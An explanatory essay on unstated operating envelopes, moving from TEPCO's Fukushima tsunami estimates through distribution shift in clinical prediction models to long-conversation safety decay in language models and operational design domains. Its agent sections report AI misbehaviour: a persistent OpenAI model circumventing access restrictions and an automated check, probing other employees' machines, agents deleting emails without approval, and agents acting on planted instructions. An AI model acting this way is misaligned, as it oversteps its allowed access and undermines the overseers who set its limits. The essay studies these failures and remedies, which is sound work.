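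The JSCE method assumed that large earthquakes would start where they had started before. None had been recorded directly off Fukushima in the Japan Trench, a deep boundary between tectonic plates, so none of the 145 simulations TEPCO ran in 2002 put one there. Using newer seabed and tide data in 2009 raised the result by only 0.4 metres, because those simulations relied on the same assumption.

A government research body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, had questioned that assumption in July 2002, warning that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could occur anywhere along the trench, including off Fukushima. To estimate the resulting tsunami, TEPCO's engineers took a model of an 1896 earthquake more than 100 km to the north and moved it to the waters off Fukushima. The estimated wave height at the intakes rose by about 3 to 4.5 metres, and the model showed flooding around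 the reactor buildings.

The 15.7 metres is the height of the flooding just south of the main buildings, so it is comparable to the 15.5 metres of flooding in 2011, not to the wave height of 13.1 metres. At the intakes, the trial gave at most 10.2 metres, about 3 metres too low.

The close match near the buildings was also partly luck. The real earthquake was much larger than the one in the trial, and wave peaks from different parts of the fault reached the plant almost together. The peaks did not coincide at Fukushima Daini, a sister plant 12 km away, where the wave was only about 9 metres high. But TEPCO could see the danger without an exact prediction, because any flood well above 10 metres would reach the buildings of Units 1–4.

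### Why TEPCO waited

TEPCO's civil engineers presented the trial calculation to senior managers on 10 June 2008. On 31 July they returned with a rough proposal for an offshore breakwater. It would cost tens of billions of yen, take about four years and lower the water at the seawater pumps by only 1 to 2 metres. A longer breakwater combined with a seawall could protect the buildings, but a breakwater might reflect waves towards neighbouring communities. The managers decided to ask JSCE how to treat earthquakes off Fukushima and to rely on JSCE's existing method until it answered. Several of those involved later told the company's investigators that they had considered the trial result unrealistic.

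The IAEA lists five reasons why TEPCO added no protection in the meantime:

- There was no record of an earthquake of about magnitude 8 off Fukushima.
- The JSCE method was the accepted standard, and other utilities used it.
- The government's disaster council and the two prefectures had also left out earthquakes in that area.
- Japanese scientists did not consider an earthquake above magnitude 9 credible in the Japan Trench.
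- The tsunami of 869 needed more research before anyone could use it to assess a nuclear site.

The IAEA rejects the first reason because Japan's records were too short. They covered only a few hundred years in detail, but safety analysts usually try to allow for events expected about once in 10,000 years. International practice was to fill such gaps with evidence from similar places. Elsewhere around the Pacific, Chile had had a magnitude 9.5 earthquake in 1960, which was the source of the plant's design wave, and Alaska had had a magnitude 9.2 earthquake in 1964. The IAEA therefore concludes that TEPCO could have assumed a magnitude above 9 for the Japan Trench.

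On the second and third reasons, the IAEA calls the consensus approach incorrect. The JSCE method gave conservative results when engineers used a suitable earthquake as input, but its standard list of earthquakes did not include one. TEPCO counted several institutions as support for its view, although they had all relied on much the same historical record.

The fourth reason does not answer the trial calculation, which had produced a flood of 15.7 metres with an earthquake of only magnitude 8.3.

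The last reason is stronger, because the evidence about the 869 tsunami was mixed. TEPCO looked for sand and mud left by the tsunami at five places along the coast and found them at the two northern sites but not the three southern ones. An earlier trial calculation that TEPCO presented in 2006 also gave a chance of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million per year for a tsunami above 10 metres. TEPCO did not treat this estimate as a real frequency, but if it was right, such a wave was too rare to fall within the usual bound.

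The experts TEPCO consulted also disagreed. One thought the company should include an earthquake off Fukushima, and another called it a difficult question. A member of the research body that had issued the 2002 warning said a utility could ignore the warning only if it had positive evidence for doing so. TEPCO had none, and the absence of past earthquakes was itself in dispute.

The IAEA mainly criticizes TEPCO for making no interim improvements while it waited for better evidence. That criticism is fairer than blaming TEPCO for not building the breakwater, which would not have been ready until about mid-2012.

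The operator of the Tokai Daini plant, further south, made a smaller change. After a 2007 estimate increased the expected tsunami height there from 4.88 to 5.72 metres above the local datum, the operator raised the wall around the plant's seawater pumps. The 2011 tsunami reached 5.4 metres, above the old estimate but below the new one.

Japan did not require plants to reassess tsunami hazards as knowledge improved, and the regulator reportedly had no power to change a plant's design basis. TEPCO writes that it reported its 2002 results to the government and received approval. But according to the IAEA, TEPCO never formally submitted them, and the regulator neither approved nor rejected them.

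The regulator's staff saw the 15.7-metre tsunami estimate on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami struck. The licence still gave the design tsunami height as 3.122 metres.

### Margin for shaking but not for water

The earthquake itself also exceeded the plant's revised design values at Units 2, 3 and 5. At Unit 2, the peak east–west acceleration was 550 gal (centimetres per second squared), against a design value of 438. But the IAEA concluded that the shaking did not seriously affect safety, because Japanese engineers calculated earthquake loads in several ways and designed for the most severe result.

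Floods leave less room for error than earthquakes. Buildings and pipes can often withstand somewhat more shaking than their designers planned for, but once water rises above a threshold, it can disable many pieces of equipment at once. The IAEA calls this a cliff-edge effect.

At the Onagawa plant, 120 km to the north, the designers of the first unit had also relied on historical records and expected a tsunami of 2 to 3 metres. The 2011 wave reached 13.8 metres, but the main buildings stood on ground 14.8 metres high.

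## The unstated operating envelope of a machine-learning model

The licence stated TEPCO's design tsunami of 3.122 metres, although that figure was far too low. A machine-learning model usually has no stated equivalent. Its developers collect past cases, run a procedure that adjusts the model until its outputs fit them, and then measure its error on cases they held back. Nobody has to decide which conditions the model must handle. The model still has an operating envelope, because its measured error is an average over the test cases and may not predict its error well in a place with a different mix of cases.

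### An error rate is an average over a distribution

Let x be the inputs to a model f, such as a patient's age, pulse and blood results, and let y be the outcome it should predict. The test cases come from a distribution P with density p(x, y). The loss ℓ is the penalty for each output, for example 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The test error estimates

R_P = E_P[ℓ(f(x), y)].

In deployment, the cases come from another distribution, Q, with density q(x, y). Anyone who expects the test error to carry over is making the environment assumption that Q is the same as P. If it isn't, reweighting the test cases gives the deployment error:

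R_Q = E_P[w(x, y) · ℓ(f(x), y)], where w(x, y) = q(x, y) / p(x, y).

A model's error in deployment is its average error on the test cases, with each case weighted by how common such cases are in deployment relative to the test set. Suppose a model is wrong for 5% of emergency patients and 20% of intensive-care patients. If 90% of the test patients were emergency patients and the rest were in intensive care, the test error is 6.5%. In a hospital with equal numbers of each, the same model has an error of 12.5%.

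Statisticians distinguish three simple kinds of distribution shift by which part of the distribution changes:

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Weight w | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | q(x) ≠ p(x) | q(y∣x) = p(y∣x) | q(x) / p(x) | Patients are older, but the risk at each age is the same |
| Label shift | q(y) ≠ p(y) | q(x∣y) = p(x∣y) | q(y) / p(y) | A disease becomes rarer, but its symptoms are the same |
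| Concept shift | q(y∣x) ≠ p(y∣x) | q(x) = p(x) | q(y∣x) / p(y∣x) | A new treatment lowers the risk for patients with the same readings |

Reweighting is impossible if the test data contain no cases of a kind that occurs in deployment, because calculating the weight requires dividing by that kind's frequency in the test data, which is zero. If the developers tested a model only on adults, no weighting of the adults' records will reveal its error on children.

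Having only a few test cases of a given kind is not much better than having none. Suppose 10 of 1,000 test patients were in intensive care, but half of the new hospital's patients are. To match that mix, each of the 10 gets a weight of 50. By a standard approximation, (Σw)² / Σw², the 1,000 weighted records carry about as much information as 40 unweighted ones.

Under concept shift, the weights depend on how outcomes relate to inputs in deployment. Developers generally need deployment outcomes to learn this relationship, and once they have them, they can measure the error directly.

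### The same test for a rarer disease

Label shift can make a medical test much less useful without any change to the test. Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 80% (it flags 80% of people with the disease) and a specificity of 90% (it clears 90% of people without it). Its positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the disease. If the prevalence is π, then

PPV = 0.8π / (0.8π + 0.1(1 − π)).

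At a prevalence of 20%, 200 people in every 1,000 have the disease. The test flags 160 of them and 80 healthy people, so the PPV is 160/240, or about 67%. At a prevalence of 2%, it flags 16 of the 20 people with the disease and 98 healthy people, so the PPV is 16/114, or about 14%.

Doctors who are used to two alerts in three being right would now find that only one in seven is. But anyone tracking overall accuracy would see a slight improvement, because the test makes 120 mistakes per 1,000 people at the higher prevalence and 102 at the lower one.

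### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and doctors find it hard to recognize early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, released a sepsis prediction model that hundreds of hospitals adopted. Epic had developed the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*.

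In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation of Epic's sepsis prediction model. They studied about 38,500 stays at their own hospital in 2018 and 2019, 7% of which involved sepsis. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. They found an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic's documentation gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

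At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 18% of all stays but only 33% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of flagged stays involved sepsis, so staff had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case. Healthcare Innovation reports that if staff reassessed patients at every alert to look for sepsis in the next four hours, they would have to evaluate 109 to find one case. Most flagged patients with sepsis had received timely antibiotics anyway. The other 183 had not, which is about one for every 38 flagged stays.

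In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explained the gap between the two AUC figures. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore predicted which patients clinicians would recognize as having sepsis, and when. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores generated after a clinician had intervened.

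Singh attributed the disagreement to differing definitions of sepsis and did not call Epic's analysis wrong. The gap is therefore closest to concept shift, because the correct answer for the same patient record could depend on the definition used. Epic's figures held only for hospitals that wanted to predict sepsis as Epic had defined it.

Epic replied that the threshold was low, which would suit a rapid response team that wanted to assess many patients, and that a higher one would reduce false alarms. That is true, but the model would also have missed more cases at a higher threshold. The AUC would have been the same, because it is calculated across all thresholds.

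Epic also said that the study had left out the tuning required before use. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, describe the first version's coefficients as static, so this tuning presumably meant choosing thresholds and procedures. If the model needs tuning, that is another assumption about its operating environment. Epic added that customers could see the full formula, but they cannot tell from the formula which patients the model works for.

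In its defence, Epic cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, in which the system was associated with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. Both studies could be right, since they measured different things in different hospitals.

### The revised model at other hospitals

Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaced the original regression with a set of decision trees, used a clinical definition of sepsis and let hospitals refit the model on their own past patients.

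*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the old and new versions of the model on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, each of which had refitted the new version. The AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version and from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new one. The new version was better at every site, but more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old one in August 2025.

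Even after refitting, the results depended heavily on the hospital. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the alert threshold had to be 14 at one site and 37 at another. At those thresholds, the PPV was between 13% and 26%. The model did worst at the two sites that each consisted only of a large specialist hospital, where patients stayed longer and tended to develop sepsis later.

Epic does state one limit on the second version: its scores are unreliable in the first hour if no complete blood count is available. Between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases at the four sites met the sepsis criteria during that period.

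At Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, Dutta and colleagues trained the second version on local data and ran it on 198,494 encounters without showing clinicians the scores. The AUC was 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85 under three standard definitions of sepsis. For predicting sepsis within the next eight hours, under the definition used in training, the AUC was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

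*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version without local refitting on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. The AUC was 0.86 with one score per stay, but 0.62 when each prediction was judged separately. The first method counts only the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, so it ignores earlier false alarms in the same patients. The paper also cites a 2025 validation on 35,076 emergency-department encounters, which found an AUC of 0.90 with one score per patient.

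Results by age in the same study show how far a real shift can depart from pure label shift. Sepsis was ten times as common in patients over 69 as in those under 34, so label shift alone would make the PPV much higher in the older group. Instead, the PPV was 13.7% in the older group and 22.9% in the younger group, because specificity was only 67.8% in the older group, compared with 99.2% in the younger.

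### Drift in a risk score for US veterans

The performance of an unchanged model can also drift within one health system. The US Veterans Health Administration scores over five million patients on their risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, applied the original 2016 coefficients to patient data from every December between 2016 and 2020. They focused on the 10% of patients with the highest scores.

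The PPV for this group fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, which meant an estimated 18,288 more false positives. Overall accuracy was 89.9% at both the start and end of the period, and the AUC was also stable, so anyone watching only those two measures would have missed the change.

The main cause was a fall in the prevalence of the outcome from 3.8% to 3.0%. The score always flags the top 10% of patients, and at both ends of the period that group included about 48% of those who were later admitted or died. The expected PPV therefore fell from about 18% (0.48 × 0.038 / 0.10) to about 14% (0.48 × 0.030 / 0.10). Nineteen inputs had also shifted markedly, including office visits and telehealth use, but removing the inputs most associated with drift and retraining the model did not reduce the drift.

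Kolla and colleagues link the change to the COVID-19 pandemic, which altered how people used healthcare, but it probably explains only part of the change. For the scores from December 2019, the prevalence had already fallen to 3.1% and the PPV to 15.7%. The 90-day period for those scores ended in March 2020, when the pandemic was only beginning to affect American hospitals.

The pandemic may have caused a more visible shift at Michigan, which paused Epic's sepsis alerts in April 2020 after nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests distribution shift as a possible cause, but notes that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short of time.

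Drift can also come from the way a hospital handles its data. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, tracked the calibration of four unchanged clinical models (how closely predicted risk matched actual risk) for 18 to 24 months after deployment. Declines in calibration were more closely associated with missing and late inputs than with changes in patient demographics. In one sepsis model, the AUC fell only from 0.80 to 0.79 in the first six months, while the calibration slope, ideally 1, fell from 0.99 to 0.86. The study was observational, so it does not establish that the data problems caused the declines.

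Relabelling a model's input can stop the model from running. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, changed the description of a type of MRI scan. The software that sent these scans to an algorithm depended on the old description, so the algorithm's weekly runs fell to zero.

### A boundary known only through data

A lift's rated load is one number that anyone with a scale can check, but a trained model's envelope has at least as many dimensions as the model has inputs, and the second Epic model has 66. Even if each input could only be high or low, there would be 2⁶⁶ combinations (about 7 × 10¹⁹), far more than any hospital could test. Most of them never occur in real patients, and a model can do well on some that were missing from its test data. But checking that each input is within its usual range is not enough, because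 a patient's readings can each be ordinary and still form a combination that is new to the model.

The boundary is also gradual. In the results from Mass General Brigham, the AUC falls from the emergency department to the ward to intensive care, but there is no obvious point at which the model stops working. Someone has to decide how much error is acceptable, which depends on the harm a missed case or a false alarm would do. Software that looks for unfamiliar inputs cannot determine the boundary either. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, point out that it cannot learn to separate familiar from unfamiliar data where the two overlap. Software that flags every change in the inputs will also flag many cases that a robust model would handle correctly.

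Engineers can often calculate a physical limit from a few measurements, as the US Army could have done for the Patriot with the Israeli data. No comparable formula can predict the sepsis model's performance at a fifth health system from its results at four others. Staff there have to run the model on their own patients and wait for the outcomes, which typically took between one day and eight weeks for the four models Kopanitsa studied.

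## Language models and agents used for longer than they were tested

The second Epic sepsis model scores every patient from the same 66 inputs, but a language model accepts almost anything a person can type. It writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, and in a conversation its input also includes its own earlier replies. Developers can turn it into an agent by giving it tools, such as a web browser or a file editor, and letting it repeatedly act on the results. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests and test it before release, but both the training and the tests depend on assumptions about the operating environment that current use often violates.

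### What ordinary safety tests assume

Most safety training assumes short exchanges. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) points out that developers mostly train models on single harmful requests and judge each response in isolation. Multi-turn tests commonly stop after three to ten turns.

*TRACE* (2026), a paper on safety in long conversations, sets out why this matters. A common training method takes a fixed prompt with a better and a worse response, and makes the better one more likely. In use, the model responds at turn t to a whole history,

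h_t = (u₁, a₁, u₂, a₂, …, u_t),

where each u is a message from the user and each a is one of the model's own replies. Those replies depend on the model, so the histories it meets in use differ from any fixed set of training prompts. This is a distribution shift that the model itself helps to produce.

Training also assumes one user. According to *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026), the usual data format gives every instruction the same "user" role, and training on human preferences typically reduces those preferences to a single score. The model therefore does not explicitly represent who is asking, what each person may see or whose wishes should prevail. If a manager and a contractor share an agent, it may treat their messages as one person's instructions.

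Simple tests also assume that the model's inputs are trustworthy. An agent that reads web pages, emails or shared documents takes in text from strangers, who can plant instructions in it. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which applications built on language models acted on planted instructions, and in which false entries in an agent's memory affected its later actions.

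Many controls on agents check one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) argues that this is no longer enough for models that work alone for hours, days or weeks, because each step can look acceptable while the steps together add up to something the user would not have approved. Earlier models also made these controls more effective by stopping and going back to the user when a restriction blocked them, but the newer model OpenAI describes often kept trying.

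Autonomous agents are now a consumer product too. OpenAI began rolling them out in ChatGPT on 1 October 2026, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

### OpenAI's warning about long conversations

On 26 August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that spring, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT began by helping him with homework, then became his only confidant and encouraged his suicide plans, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They alleged that OpenAI's monitoring system had flagged more than 200 of his mentions of suicide and that the company never stopped the conversations.

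OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) the same day. In it, the company acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that, as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly give a crisis line number when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

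Like the US Army's warning about "very long run times" for the Patriot, the statement does not define "long". OpenAI may not have had a number to give. The Patriot's clock lost the same amount of time every hour, but the risk in a conversation presumably depends on its content as well as its length.

OpenAI denied responsibility for the death in a court filing that November. It said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Neither the number of referrals nor the August statement, which concerned the safeguards in general, shows whether the safeguards weakened in Raine's case. That depends on when the referrals came and what ChatGPT wrote between them.

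OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes changes announced that May. The company trained ChatGPT to use warning signs from earlier in a conversation when interpreting a later request. It also introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes that carry such signs into other conversations. A separate model writes the notes, and the system keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns.

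In OpenAI's internal tests of long single conversations, the rate of safe responses rose by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. In tests across several conversations, the increases were 39% and 52%, respectively. OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates, so a 50% increase could be a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The test cases were simulated and deliberately difficult, so the figures do not show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

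### Safe responses under sustained pressure

Salmani and Lewis measured the decline in three open-weight models. They gave each model two harmful requests, one for specialized medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and a separate model, Llama Guard 4, labelled each response safe or unsafe.

For short conversations, they had each side write two alternative messages at every turn, which produced 2,048 paths per starting prompt, and repeated this with ten random seeds. For long ones, they sampled 2,500 conversations for each combination of model and request. The share of safe responses fell in every case:

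| Model | Request | 1st response | 6th response | 51st response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Each figure is the share of responses that were safe at that point. The share of conversations that stayed safe throughout cannot be higher than the lowest figure in its row, and is probably well below it.

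Salmani and Lewis report no significance test. The short experiment has only 20 first responses per combination, two from each of ten seeds, and later responses from the same seed share much of their history. But chance is unlikely to explain falls of at least 39 percentage points in all six combinations.

It is less clear how far the result extends, because the models are small, the experiment used only two requests, and no person checked Llama Guard's labels. The experiment also doesn't isolate length, because repeated pressure and the model's earlier concessions build up as the conversation gets longer. The simulated user's messages generally became safer by Llama Guard's standard while the responses got worse, which suggests that the conversation history affected the responses, although a mild follow-up question can still pursue a harmful aim.

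### The same messages with more history

Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating the effect of length in *DelusionEval*. They took real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots, replayed stretches of up to 20 messages to newer models, and scored the reply to each user message. They never fed the new replies back into the conversation, so a model's own concessions could not build up.

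When 350 earlier messages from the same conversation were added, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. The two figures may not be fully comparable, because only excerpts from late in a conversation have 350 earlier messages to add.

After allowing for how often the chatbot had already behaved in the same way, an extra 100 messages raised delusional content by about 4 percentage points and lowered discouragement of harm by about 4. The extra messages had no distinguishable effect on flattery or on helping with harm. The automated judge's labels matched human labels 77.9% of the time.

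Newer models can still be much better overall. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 discouraged harm in 63.2% of the relevant replies, compared with 25.0% in the original conversations, although Moore and colleagues chose those conversations because they were harmful. Length probably matters less for some other qualities. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026), a study of factual answers, called the evidence scant and the effect of length on truthfulness an open question.

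### Four turns against ten

For agents, the best controlled comparison is a supplementary experiment in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026). The paper's main benchmark has 1,072 simulated work tasks in which an automated user presses an agent to overstep its authority or ignore a problem. In one task, the agent has to prepare a building permit for completion while a fire inspection is outstanding. The agent has at most four turns.

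An experiment tested whether a four-turn limit missed later failures by running 180 of these scenarios with limits of both four and ten turns, using the same model and instructions. Agents behaved unsafely in 78 scenarios (43.3%) with the four-turn limit and 89 (49.4%) with the ten-turn limit.

Jia and colleagues used an exact McNemar test, which counts only the scenarios whose outcome changed. Their reported p-value of 0.035 and the net increase of 11 unsafe scenarios imply that 17 scenarios went from safe to unsafe and 6 went from unsafe to safe. If the number of turns made no difference, changes in each direction would be equally likely, and an imbalance at least this large would occur about 3.5% of the time.

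The unsafe share rose most clearly in long-horizon instability, a category in which small errors build up over many steps. It went from 22 of 35 scenarios (62.9%) to 28 (80.0%), with p = 0.031. In objective drift, where the agent gradually replaces its original goal, it stayed at 62.9%. Across the other 14 categories, it rose from 34 to 39 of 110 scenarios, which was not a significant increase, judging by the published figures.

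The significant results are fairly weak, because both p-values are just under the usual 0.05 threshold and neither would pass a standard correction for the three tests. The judge was another language model, GPT-5.4. When people labelled 160 of the four-turn runs, 78.1% of their labels matched the judge's, and pairs of people agreed with each other on 80.0%. Nobody reported a similar check on the ten-turn runs, so part of the increase could come from the judge rating longer records more harshly. The five models also included older ones, such as GPT-4o mini.

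The increase is also much smaller than it would be if every turn carried the same independent risk, in which case 43.3% over four turns would become about 76% over ten. Some runs ended before the limit, but many failures also come early. In a separate analysis of 170 unsafe runs, 93 had their first unsafe act within two turns. A four-turn test would therefore find most of the agents that fail early, but it would underestimate failures that develop over more turns.

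### Instructions that disappear during a long task

An agent that works for hours can produce more text than its model can take in at once. The software then replaces the older text with a summary, a step called context compaction. This also breaks the assumption that the user's instructions will still be there when the agent acts on them.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that forced compaction, which replaces earlier context with a summary, hardly changed the task scores of models that can take in a million tokens (words or parts of words). But in real programming sessions, the summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions of what to build. A developer who tracked only task scores would see almost no change even if the agent had lost its restrictions.

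*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives an example in which a summary left out the user's requirement for approval and described the task only as deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user asked the agent to continue, it deleted ten emails without approval. The paper also tested extracting such constraints and storing them separately from the summary. With this remedy, more than 90% of the constraints survived, and agents complied with them in 93.4% to 96.3% of cases.

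### A model that kept trying

In 2026 OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model it had designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an open problem in geometry. OpenAI had evaluated the model before this limited internal use, but in July the company reported failures that those evaluations had missed.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its user had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the contest's instructions were to submit them to a public website. The model followed the contest's instructions and got around the restrictions on outside access after about an hour of trying. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

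In another case, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted to the same problem. When an automated check blocked it, it got around the check and told the user it was doing so. Earlier models would probably have done no harm in either situation because they gave up sooner. The restrictions had worked partly because of this lack of persistence, so they were less reliable for a more persistent model.

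OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new evaluations. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained this one to remember them better. It added a monitor that considers the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor.

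OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. That is encouraging, but the company was assessing its own work and gave no detection rate. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, and only a timeout prevented damage.

OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour, and that evaluations should match the length and variety of real tasks. That is hard to do for a task lasting weeks, and harder when a model can detect that it is being tested.

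### Why a new tool changes the envelope

Bisconti and colleagues describe an agent as a model, a harness and an environment. The harness is the software around the model that determines which tools the model can call, what it remembers and which actions need permission. The environment is whatever those actions can affect, such as files, databases or web pages. The same model poses different risks in different harnesses. For example, a model without permission to write files cannot damage them, however badly it responds.

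One benchmark puts an agent in a simulated office, where a user asks for harmless edits and later for a risky one. It counts a failure only when the agent leaves a file in an unsafe state, which happened in 44.4% of cases across nine models. Some of the models were also tested in commercial harnesses. In one, GPT-5.3's failure rate was 3.8%, but the harness also kept it from doing much of the harmless work. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed in 20.5% of cases in the original harness and 24.4% in another. A low failure rate can therefore come from an agent that does very little, and a result from one harness may not hold in another.

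Tests that check only a model's text can also miss what it does with tools. In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) asked agents to delete a patient's record "just for fun". Some refused in writing, then read the database over several turns and tried to remove the record anyway. The study used only four tasks and older models such as GPT-4o, so its results do not show how common this is today. But it also cites controlled experiments in which access to tools led models to break rules they followed when given the same prompts as text only.

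A safety claim for an agent has to specify the model, the harness and the environment. Suppose developers have thoroughly tested an agent that can read web pages and its user's calendar. If they then let it send email, a planted instruction on a web page could lead it to send the calendar to a stranger. The model is the same and the email tool may work perfectly, but the earlier tests never covered an agent that could do all three. The Ariane 5 engineers made a similar mistake when they relied on a guidance unit that had been qualified for another rocket.

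Ten optional tools allow 1,024 combinations, so developers cannot retest every one after each change. It makes sense to start with changes that let an agent send, alter or delete something it could previously only read. Losing access can also matter. In one of OpenAI's replays, the model found that a resource it had been using was missing, and it began exploring other machines, including some that belonged to other employees, which it failed to enter.

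## Writing the assumptions down

An agent's developers can't test every combination of tools, tasks and inputs, but they can write down the conditions their tests covered. Developers of automated vehicles already do something similar in an operational design domain (ODD), which lists the roads, weather and speeds they designed a vehicle for. Regulators can tie a robotaxi permit to the ODD.

### Attributes, ranges and exclusions

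The engineering association SAE International (2021) defines the ODD in its standard J3016 as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system "is specifically designed to function". These conditions can include places, weather, times of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. One of the standard's examples is a driverless vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour.

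That example has three attributes, each with a permitted range. An ODD for public roads needs many more, and ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), the standard ISO 34503, sorts them into three groups. Scenery covers whatever stays in place, such as lanes, junctions and traffic lights. Environmental conditions include weather, airborne particles, light and data connections. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself. The standard's format allows inclusions, exclusions and conditional rules, with objective boundaries.

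An ODD is then the set of conditions in which every attribute is within its range, no exclusion applies and every conditional rule holds. Suppose a shuttle bus has these rules:

- Include speeds up to 40 km/h and rain up to 10 mm per hour.
- Exclude unlit roads at night.
- If rain exceeds 2 mm per hour, allow speeds only up to 25 km/h.

At 35 km/h in 5 mm of rain per hour, speed and rainfall are each within their own ranges, but the combination puts the bus outside its operational design domain (ODD). A list of separate minimums and maximums would not show this.

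Some limits also need a duration. SAE International describes a motorway system that needs clearly visible lane lines and can ask a person to take over. If the lines disappear briefly, the system can rely on a digital map or follow the vehicle ahead, and this need not count as leaving the ODD. Without an allowance like this, the system would ask the person to take over at every patch of worn paint. If the lines stay hidden for longer, it does ask.

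ISO distinguishes the operational design domain from the target operational domain, the conditions in which people intend to use the vehicle. Comparing the two before deployment shows which conditions the design doesn't cover. The specification of Ariane 5's guidance unit did not allow such a comparison.

ISO accepts that no practical ODD will cover everything in the target domain, so the vehicle needs a fallback for when it leaves the ODD. The standard sets neither monitoring requirements nor basic test procedures for the ODD attributes.

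### Aircraft and trains

Aircraft designers have long recorded operating conditions, but EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, considers the existing process too informal for AI. In its concept paper on machine learning, EASA asks for an operational domain for the whole system and a more detailed operational design domain (ODD) for the machine-learning part. For a camera that helps pilots land, the operational domain might give the minimum visibility, and the ODD might add sun glare and image blur.

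Developers use the more detailed description to decide which data to collect for training and what to monitor in service, so a condition missing from it may also be missing from the training data. Werner (2026) says in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA gives only limited guidance on how to translate assumptions about the system into requirements for the machine-learning part. If engineers don't record which assumption each requirement came from, someone who later finds a limit on image contrast may not know which weather it was meant to cover.

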